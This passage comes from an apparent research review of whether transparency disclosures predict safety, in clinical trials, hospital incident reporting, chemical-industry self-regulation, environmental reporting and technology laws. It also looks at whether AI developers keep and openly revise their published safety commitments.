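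Reporting improved sharply after the law for trials that supported the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials from before the law and for all 41 from after it. Among trials without a positive result, 17 of the 29 earlier ones were unpublished or had a misleading write-up, compared with one of the six later ones.

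In a follow-up to the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think the law and other policy changes played a major role in the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway.

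The accuracy of journal reporting differed a lot among the four drugs. Journals accurately reported all four negative trials of vortioxetine but none of the five negative trials of vilazodone. Vilazodone's benefit in the FDA's data was 0.16, below the four-drug average of 0.24. This fits the idea that companies with weaker products have more to hide, but four drugs is a very small sample, and the study concerns the drugs' effectiveness, not their safety.

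Many organisers still don't comply with the law. In April 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to post results. It had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law and are past their deadline (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The 29.6% doesn't include studies that posted their results late, so the share that missed the deadline is probably higher.

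The near-perfect record of trials behind approved drugs may reflect the FDA's power over those companies' sales. The threat of penalties is weak for other trials. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, but its website showed no fines for the previous five years, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

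Safety results are also more likely to stay unpublished than results about benefits. RAPS describes a study of trials that companies were required or had agreed to run after their drugs were approved. Companies published 94.4% of the completed trials on how well a drug worked, but only 75% of those on safety.

An AI developer could borrow the idea of a register by announcing its tests before running them. Readers could then see whether any results were missing, which they can't do with a model card that lists only the tests the developer chose to include.

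### Scores for whole companies

Several groups have assessed the openness of drug companies rather than of single trials. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* examined the websites of the 50 companies with the highest prescription sales in 2015 and found a general promise to disclose trial information on 26 of them. All 26 companies belonged to at least one of two trade associations that had agreed on five joint principles for sharing data, so a promise indicated little about a company beyond its membership. Only 16 of the 30 member companies publicly committed to all five principles.

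The Good Pharma Scorecard rates companies on their trial transparency practices, and Turner and colleagues mention it as a possible incentive for recent improvements. *Empirical Study on the Transparency of Security Risk Information* sets out a score for listed drug companies in China. The score covers governance and financial information as well as the safety of production and sales, so it mixes safety with other subjects, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

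None of the studies above compares drug companies' transparency scores with their later recalls, safety warnings and withdrawn products. That comparison would be the closest match to the question about AI developers, but it would be hard to interpret, because a company that publishes more gives outsiders more chances to find something wrong.

### How published results exposed a possible danger

This happened to GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. In 2004 GSK settled a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of concealing unfavourable trials of a different drug, the antidepressant paroxetine. As part of the settlement, it agreed to post its trial results online.

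For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, outside researchers asked the FDA for its data on six antidepressants. The files lacked key results for nine trials in which the drug had shown no significant benefit. The researchers found the missing results for four of them on GSK's website.

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 rosiglitazone trials covering almost 28,000 patients. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* points out that many of these results came from trial registers and had never appeared in a journal. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than with the comparison treatments, with a wide margin of error (3% to 98%).

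A second analysis that year covered four trials and found a similar increase in heart attacks and about twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in deaths from heart disease. *Thiazolidinediones* describes both analyses and reports that the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to a higher risk. The FDA then required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the drug's label. According to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*, rosiglitazone later left the European market, and the United States severely restricted it.

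Researchers disagreed about whether the danger was real. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* argues that none of the trials was designed to study heart problems, and that the increase in heart attacks is not statistically significant under other methods, which may suit the data better. In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich and colleagues re-analysed the trials in several ways. Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had done their own earlier analysis, replied that the risk looked much the same whichever method was used.

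RECORD, a trial that European regulators had requested in 2000, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Patients on rosiglitazone were about as likely as the others to go to hospital with heart disease or die of it. They had 14% more heart attacks, but there were so few heart attacks in the trial that the true figure could have been anywhere from 20% fewer to 63% more. The trial did find more heart failure. An independent review that the FDA later requested confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

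The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A true 20% increase in heart attacks from rosiglitazone would fall within the margins of error of both RECORD and the 2007 analysis.

GSK's published results made the company look more transparent and its drug look more dangerous. A rival with an equally risky drug and no public results might have received no warning, so a study comparing transparency scores with safety warnings could have found that more transparent companies sold more dangerous drugs. GSK published the results after a lawsuit, so its openness wasn't good evidence of its attitude to safety either.

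Whether publication helped patients depends on whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, which is disputed. If it does, doctors had good reason to prescribe something else, but if it doesn't, some patients lost a useful drug. Either way, publication let outsiders examine evidence that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

### Hospitals that report more incidents

Since 2003, staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) have been able to report patient safety incidents, which are events that harmed or could have harmed a patient, to a national database. The NHS also publishes a mortality index for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The index compares the number of patients who died with the number expected given their ages and illnesses. A trust can't improve its score by keeping quiet about mistakes, and there is no comparable measure for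 AI developers.

Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found that hospitals that reported more incidents had better safety cultures, according to their staff, and better risk-management ratings. But they found no apparent link between reporting and mortality.

One possible explanation was that staff still reported too few incidents for a link to show. Reporting had grown a great deal by the time of the next large study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). It used rank correlation to compare each trust's reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other measures.

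| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality index | -0.01 | No |
| Patients' ratings of care | 0.09 | No |
| Legal claims per bed | -0.15 | No |
| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | -0.18 | Yes |

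The reporting rate was related to whether staff said they reported incidents, but not clearly to whether they had seen any. This suggests that the rate mainly reflects willingness to report, although all the correlations are weak. (The paper's abstract also links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but its tables show no significant relationship for overall reporting. Trusts that reported more harm had more claims.)

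With about 148 trusts, the true correlation between reporting and mortality could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.17 to 0.15. The study makes a strong link unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. The mortality index is also an imperfect measure of safety, because many hospital deaths are unavoidable. *Are we reporting enough, or too much?* (Richardson, Barton and colleagues, 2025) used measures of avoidable mortality instead, and also found no association with reporting.

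Hospital reporting systems miss most harm to patients. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of patients' case notes that found the English system captured about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A US government report put the figure for Medicare patients at 14%. According to the editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety*, monthly incident counts are "largely uninformative", except as a guide to how willing staff are to report.

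### Why a high rate is hard to interpret

A hospital can have a high reporting rate because its staff are open, because it harms more patients, or both. In this invented example, three very different hospitals each report three times as many incidents as a typical one.

| Hospital | Incidents per 1,000 admissions | Share that staff report | Reports per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100 | 5% | 5 |
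| More open | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| More dangerous | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| More open and more dangerous | 150 | 10% | 15 |

An inspector who sees only the last column can't tell which hospital needs help, and AI incident records have the same ambiguity.

The kinds of incident staff report can help to separate these explanations. Hutchinson and colleagues found that slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals with high reporting rates. Staff at those hospitals probably also reported problems that staff at other hospitals did not. If the hospitals were simply more dangerous in every way, the share should have been about the same.

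Reports of deaths may be a slightly better measure of safety than incident reports in general, since a death is hard to overlook. In Howell and colleagues' data, trusts with higher mortality reported somewhat more deaths from safety incidents (a correlation of 0.16). But rules and habits also affect how many deaths are reported. In June 2010, England made it compulsory to report such deaths, and over the next two years the quarterly number rose from 698 to 912 (about 30%), according to *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*. Reports of all incidents, most of them still voluntary, rose by 17% over the same period, so a growing willingness to report probably explains part of the increase in reported deaths.

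Hospitals still record incidents at very different rates. In the first three months of 2026, acute trusts, which run general hospitals, recorded between 9 and 124 incidents for every 1,000 days that patients spent in bed, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Patients at one trust were probably not nearly 14 times as likely to suffer an incident as patients at another. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate a more open culture. In *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* (2025), NHS England advised against using the rates to compare trusts directly.

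### Openness among staff

Candour looks like a better predictor of safety when researchers measure it by surveying staff instead of counting reports. *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates* (Toffolutti and Stuckler, 2019) used the NHS staff survey to score openness at 137 trusts from 2012 to 2014. Each extra point on a standardised openness scale was associated with 6.48% lower mortality, after adjusting for the trusts' operating capacity.

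This can be true even though reporting rates are unrelated to mortality. Openness leads staff to report more incidents and may also help a hospital prevent deaths, while dangerous care produces more incidents to report and more deaths. If both happen, high reporting rates come partly from safer hospitals and partly from more dangerous ones, and the effects of openness and dangerous care on the correlation can cancel out.

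Toffolutti and Stuckler conclude that openness has improved care, but their comparison can't establish that. Good managers might produce both openness and low mortality, or staff might find it easier to speak freely where few patients die unexpectedly. Their study does suggest that an outside group could assess AI developers by surveying employees anonymously about whether they can report a problem without being punished. The answers might reveal more than the company's own whistleblowing policy.

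It is less clear whether regulators can create this kind of openness by demanding documents. England requires hospital trusts to publish information about patients' deaths and what the trusts have learned from those deaths. In the first three years, at most half of the trusts submitted data on all six required subjects, and a few submitted nothing, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency. Trusts became better at identifying, reporting and investigating deaths, but there was no good evidence that patients were safer.

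## Performative compliance in industry and technology regulation

Performative compliance means meeting the formal requirements of a disclosure duty without changing the conduct that the duty is meant to govern. Any law that requires a document can produce the document without making anyone safer, as with England's rule on publishing information about patients' deaths. A company can comply in this way without lying, for example by reporting that it has a safety committee, a written procedure and a responsible officer when none of them affects what its engineers do.

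### How paper and practice come apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can more easily answer a claim of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

Official procedures are general, however, and don't fit some of the particular problems that arise in daily work. Managers could enforce them strictly, but this would slow the work and create a record of every lapse. Many instead keep the procedures officially in place, let staff solve problems informally and avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan call this gap between an organisation's displayed procedures and its actual work **decoupling**. Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore information about how many patients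 they cure. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value, because inspection would imply that they doubted the organisation's competence or good faith.

If this theory applies to AI developers, companies under the same outside pressure will publish similar documents while their practices differ, so scoring the documents will reveal little about the practices. The theory also suggests why candour is rare. An organisation that admits its procedures don't match its work would lose the legitimacy that the procedures were supposed to provide.

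Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the results. AI developers' customers are in this position, because they can't easily tell whether safeguards would prevent a rare disaster. But a gap between written rules and practice doesn't prove that the practice is bad, since staff who believe in the official purpose may do good work in ways the rules don't describe.

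### A detailed plan for an oil spill

The sociologist Lee Clarke applied a similar idea to emergency plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organisations write for disasters they have little experience of. These plans serve mainly to persuade regulators and the public that such disasters can be controlled.

One of his cases is the oil spill plan for Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, a company owned by a group of oil firms, had planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels and promised to get equipment to an accident within about five hours. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than 250,000 barrels. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and the first equipment took more than 12 hours to arrive.

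The five-hour promise was precise, and an inspector could have tested it with an unannounced drill, but nobody could tell from the plan alone whether the barge was ready.

Cho, Maurice and colleagues (2016), in *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?*, review a 1992 study by Dennis Patten, who found a significant increase in the environmental content of other oil companies' annual reports after the Exxon Valdez spill. The increase was related to a company's size and whether it owned part of Alyeska, the operator of the Trans-Alaska pipeline. One would expect this pattern if companies write more after an accident to protect their reputations.

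### A safety programme without inspectors

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program went on to pollute less. The program's codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives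 signed the assessments. The program did not require outside verification, and the industry association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox had an unusually good measure of outcomes. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, whether or not they belong to any programme. The researchers used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies.

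A simple total would have treated a pound of arsenic like a pound of rubbing alcohol. The researchers therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

weight = 1 ÷ the number of pounds whose accidental release requires an emergency report

That number is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counts 5,000 times as much. The researchers then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and classed a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

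Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care when it began if they were larger, better known, dirtier, or in a dirtier branch of the industry. The next table shows how much faster or slower members improved than non-members from 1990 to 1996, after adjusting for size, starting emissions and other differences. The unit is roughly the typical spread in emissions among similar facilities, and a negative number means members improved more slowly.

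| Comparison | Members' extra improvement per year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | -0.045 | Yes |
| Within each company over time | -0.070 | No |
| Between facilities | -0.021 | Yes |
| Within each facility over time | -0.009 | No |

The comparisons over time control for lasting differences between members and non-members, but their estimates of the effect of membership rely on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members down, though they are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

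They caution that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier, much as a candid AI developer can look more dangerous than its rivals. If members also overstated their 1990 emissions, they may have been cleaner than they looked and had fewer easy improvements left to make. The study measured routine releases, so members could have improved in other ways, such as preventing accidents.

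The programme might have helped the public even if membership was a bad sign for a buyer. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. In the comparison between companies, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led to more improvement among non-members than members, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

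### Do polluters write more or less?

The evidence from Responsible Care is about membership of a programme. Other researchers have scored what companies wrote about the environment and compared the scores with the companies' pollution, which is closer to scoring AI developers' documents. Two of the best-known studies of this kind reached opposite conclusions.

In *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Patten (2002) found that companies with worse pollution disclosed more. But in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) found that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more.

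| | Patten | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 131 American companies in polluting and cleaner industries | 191 American companies in the five most polluting industries |
| Documents | Annual reports for 1990 | Environmental and social reports, and websites |
| What scored points | Discussion of subjects such as environmental policy and pollution control | Items in an index that follows the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines for sustainability reports |
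| Who disclosed more | Worse performers | Better performers |

The difference in samples could explain part of the conflict. Cho and colleagues report that in Patten's data, the link between pollution and disclosure was stronger in industries that people don't usually associate with pollution. Most companies in those industries face little public pressure over the environment, but one with unusually high toxic releases attracts attention and has more to explain. Clarkson and colleagues studied only industries where every company had reason to expect questions.

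The kind of disclosure the researchers counted also matters. A heavy polluter can easily add a paragraph about its concern for the environment to its annual report. Clarkson and colleagues gave most of the points in their index to "hard" disclosures, such as measured emissions, which are difficult for a poor performer to imitate. They also looked only at disclosures that companies could have left out. Their result fits the economists' theory that better companies volunteer facts that worse companies can't truthfully match, while Patten's result fits the idea that companies write to repair their reputations.

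For AI, this suggests that scores for precise results and scores for how much a developer writes could have opposite relationships with safety. But the evidence for that explanation is mixed. According to Cho and colleagues, a 2007 study by Ling applied Clarkson and colleagues' framework to 74 American companies, using a different measure of pollution, and found that worse performers disclosed more. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) similarly found that, among 15 chemical companies, those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and more trouble complying with environmental law. Even Clarkson and colleagues found patterns in their data that reputation repair explained better than the economists' theory did.

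Pooled studies don't clearly show whether better or worse environmental performers disclose more. Cho and colleagues combined earlier research on 2,672 companies and found no association between disclosure and performance, and no sign that the relationship had changed as environmental laws became stricter. *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Doan and Sassen, 2020) used 62 studies and found that worse performers disclosed slightly more. It also confirmed that the choice of measures affected the results.

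Documents can contain information about performance even when their average correlation with it is near zero. Two of the studies that Cho and colleagues review found that very good and very bad performers both disclosed more than companies in the middle. Suppose five companies, ranked from worst to best, write 10, 4, 2, 4 and 10 pages about the environment. The correlation between rank and pages is exactly zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could tell that a company with 10 pages was either the best or the worst, though they would need other evidence to tell which.

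Broad promises have predicted good conduct no better than environmental reports have. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, that committed them to serving workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the companies that signed with others in the same industries, and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and had paid more in penalties. The pledge named almost nothing that anyone could check, so this finding is better evidence about vague promises than about precise ones. Recorded violations also depend on where inspectors look, and they may have looked more closely at the signatories, some of which were among the most conspicuous companies in the country.

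### When companies keep their word

The nuclear power industry's own safety programme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, greatly reduced the risk of accidents, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme had a government regulator behind it. The institute twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect the plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The programme also involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and regulation had reduced competition between them, so the threat of inspection may not fully explain the programme's success.

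King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties, administered by outsiders who know enough to judge each company. These outsiders could be independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups instead of a government agency, provided they can get the information they need.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of government more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

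The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox's argument for penalties, but they could both be true if companies make promises for one reason and keep them for another. A company that promises to reform in order to avoid a fine may get what it wants as soon as it makes the promise, while a company that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep working on the reforms. If this is right, a regulator that pressures AI developers into publishing commitments, and then doesn't inspect the developers, is likely to get commitments they have little reason to keep.

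Scrutiny may also make companies' reports more representative. Some companies practise selective disclosure, reporting their relatively harmless effects on the environment and leaving out worse ones. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study of 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, found that companies did this less when they faced more scrutiny or were headquartered in countries more exposed to global norms. A selective report would still look precise, so this finding is better evidence about candour than about precision.

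An industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He says programmes that work have features such as outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to revise the rules as circumstances change.

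### An audit law that left employers to decide whether it applied

Technology laws give more recent examples. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

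Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might be ignoring the law, might have no such tool or might have decided that its tool isn't covered.

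In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency also relied heavily on complaints, although an applicant who never receives a notice may not know to complain.

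An employer can comply fully without making its hiring any fairer, because the law sets no pass mark for the audit and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with poor results. It relies on applicants, journalists and the employer to act on the figures. That could work if enough employers published their audits, but the few published ones may come disproportionately from employers with good results.

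### Billions of records on social media

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large social media platforms to submit a separate record, called a statement of reasons, to a public database each time they decide to remove or restrict a user's content. They also publish periodic reports with totals. In July 2025 the European Commission introduced standard templates for the reports, so that outsiders could compare platforms and check the reports against the database.

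*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the templates, together with 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms studied had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms gave conflicting information in the reports and the database because they used different procedures for each.

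YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Companies and tourists can also count as users, but Trujillo and colleagues reached only 28.5 million after adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists. Google, which owns YouTube, said in the same report that the number of users shouldn't generally exceed the number of people and businesses in a country. It blamed unclear official guidance and said it was difficult to recognise one person on several devices, although the figures were for users who had signed in. The error could matter because platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU have extra duties.

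The number was precise and was entered in the right box of an official template. But the standard format also helped outsiders catch the problem, since it let them compare the figure with population statistics.

Accurate records may still not show what the public wants to know. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, for example, people wanted to know whether platforms were doing more to stop manipulation. The platforms' risk reports described measures to protect the elections, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for signs of such measures in 1.58 billion moderation decisions from the eight months around the elections. They found no meaningful change in the moderation that platforms reported.

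This could be decoupling, in which election policies had little effect on moderation. But the platforms may have changed their practices in ways that the database doesn't capture. Earlier researchers had criticised platforms for choosing vague categories and leaving optional fields blank, and Tessa and colleagues found that these problems persisted a year after the database opened. Even with more than a billion records, they couldn't tell whether the platforms had failed to act or had acted but not shown it.

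### Two Californian disclosure laws

California requires data brokers, companies that buy and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, to register with the state. Brokers must also publish how many requests they receive from people who want to see their data, delete it or stop its sale. The state required these figures partly to help researchers and regulators spot businesses that systematically refuse requests.

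*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) checked all 522 registered data brokers and found that only 9% met all the reporting requirements. About half published the number of deletion requests they had received. The researchers couldn't use the state's registry to fill in the gaps because it automatically replaced missing answers with zeros, so a broker that had ignored the question looked the same as one that had received no requests.

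The researchers then examined how a sample of 250 brokers handled requests, which the published figures were supposed to show. They found that 43% made it impossible for people to use all their privacy rights. Some had broken links or email addresses. In 64% of cases, the process had at least one feature that made a request harder, such as asking for the same personal details on several forms. A regulator who read only the published totals could attribute a low total to a lack of public interest when the cause was a broken form. Outside audits of data brokers don't become compulsory until 2028.

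California's law on AI training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used, including its sources and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways such a law can fall short. The law may require facts that don't serve its purpose, it may lack a way to check the disclosures, and the disclosures may not change what developers or the public do.

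Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. The developer can comply by stating that its data includes copyrighted books from the web. That is true, and the developer might have preferred not to admit it, but the novelist still doesn't know whether her book was used. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer could instead let people submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. A general disclosure is also of little help to someone worried about their personal information, because learning that a dataset contains personal information doesn't reveal whose it is.

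Checking the summaries is also hard. A model may have learned from a book without repeating it, so testers can't rule out that the book was in the training data just because the model doesn't quote it. They are even less likely to learn from the model whether people agreed to the use of their data or how much the workers who labelled it were paid. Shen and colleagues expect that pressure to verify such claims may have to come from consumers, data workers or suppliers who already know that a developer's account is wrong.

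## Whether AI developers keep the commitments they publish

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. If they often ignore their commitments or rewrite inconvenient ones, precise wording will be a poor guide to what they do.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is uncertain how effective safety frameworks are, because most are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard external audits. They also think it is too early to judge in detail how laws such as California's affect risks.

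### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers independently answered all 30 for each company. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

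The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The tables give 23% because they credit Palantir with all three points for this commitment, whereas the text lists it among 11 companies that earned none.)

Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, but Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the company itself had published, so the scores partly measure disclosure. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would score zero, and one that described security it didn't have could get full marks. The average score of 53% therefore doesn't mean that the average company kept about half its promises. A researcher who found that companies with precise documents scored higher would be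 comparing one measure of disclosure with another.

Some of the points were also easy to earn. Every company got a point for sharing information because all of them had joined a government consortium on AI safety. Anthropic got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because its models don't produce any. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

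The results are more informative for the commitment to report publicly on models, because the companies had promised to publish. They were much more willing to publish their models' strengths than information that might reveal weaknesses. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had a high total score but didn't earn the point for reporting its main model's limitations.

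### Scores for vague and precise promises

Wang and colleagues single out one commitment as exceptionally vague. In it, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and privacy, and protect children. The commitments on model weights and on finding security flaws name more specific measures, such as a programme to detect insider threats and rewards for people who report problems. The table shows the total points all 16 companies earned for each kind of commitment, with Palantir given no points for protecting model weights.

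| Kind of commitment | Questions | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Vague: safety teams, safety research, privacy, children | 4 | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| More precise: protecting weights, rewards for reporting flaws | 5 | 19 of 80 (24%) |

Companies seem to have kept their vague promises more than twice as often as their more precise ones. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for almost any constructive step towards a vague promise, while they required evidence of a particular measure for a more precise one. Companies also have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

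The scores within the vague commitment vary a lot too. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing safety research, but only two earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. For the second, the scorers turned a vague promise into a demanding test by requiring evidence that a company had a named team with enough resources or authority to deal with risks. The difference in the table probably reflects how hard the points were to earn, so it can't show whether companies are more likely to keep precise promises.

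### Changing the promise

A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Updating a framework as models change is reasonable, and OpenAI calls its own a "living document", but readers who rely on a commitment need to know when it has changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often AI developers disclose material changes to their published commitments. A silent revision is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions, containing 710 commitment instances, from seven developers.

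Zhu takes a commitment from the older version and looks for its counterpart in the newer one. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who carries it out, or what the developer will disclose. Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the developer's change log or announcement would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

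| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Describes the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI speeding up AI research, with "2x" as an example | The same threshold without a number | Mentions that it "sharpened" its thresholds | Partly announced |
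| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling external research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Doesn't mention it | Silent |

Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of the revision. They contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 out. Zhu calculates two rates:

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

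strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, about a third of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. If these count as material changes too, the share falls to just under half. A framework can therefore grow longer and cover more subjects while its older commitments become weaker.

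Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were about as likely to mention either kind of change, but more likely to leave out the direction when they weakened a commitment. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and changed this to at least every twelve months. Its change log described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

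### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding under Zhu's instructions. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest, and later re-examined 249 rows on which repeated runs of the model had differed from the existing codes. No one else coded the documents independently. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disagreements. All the models used were versions of Claude, and Anthropic's policy is among the documents they coded.

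Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement on that second question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

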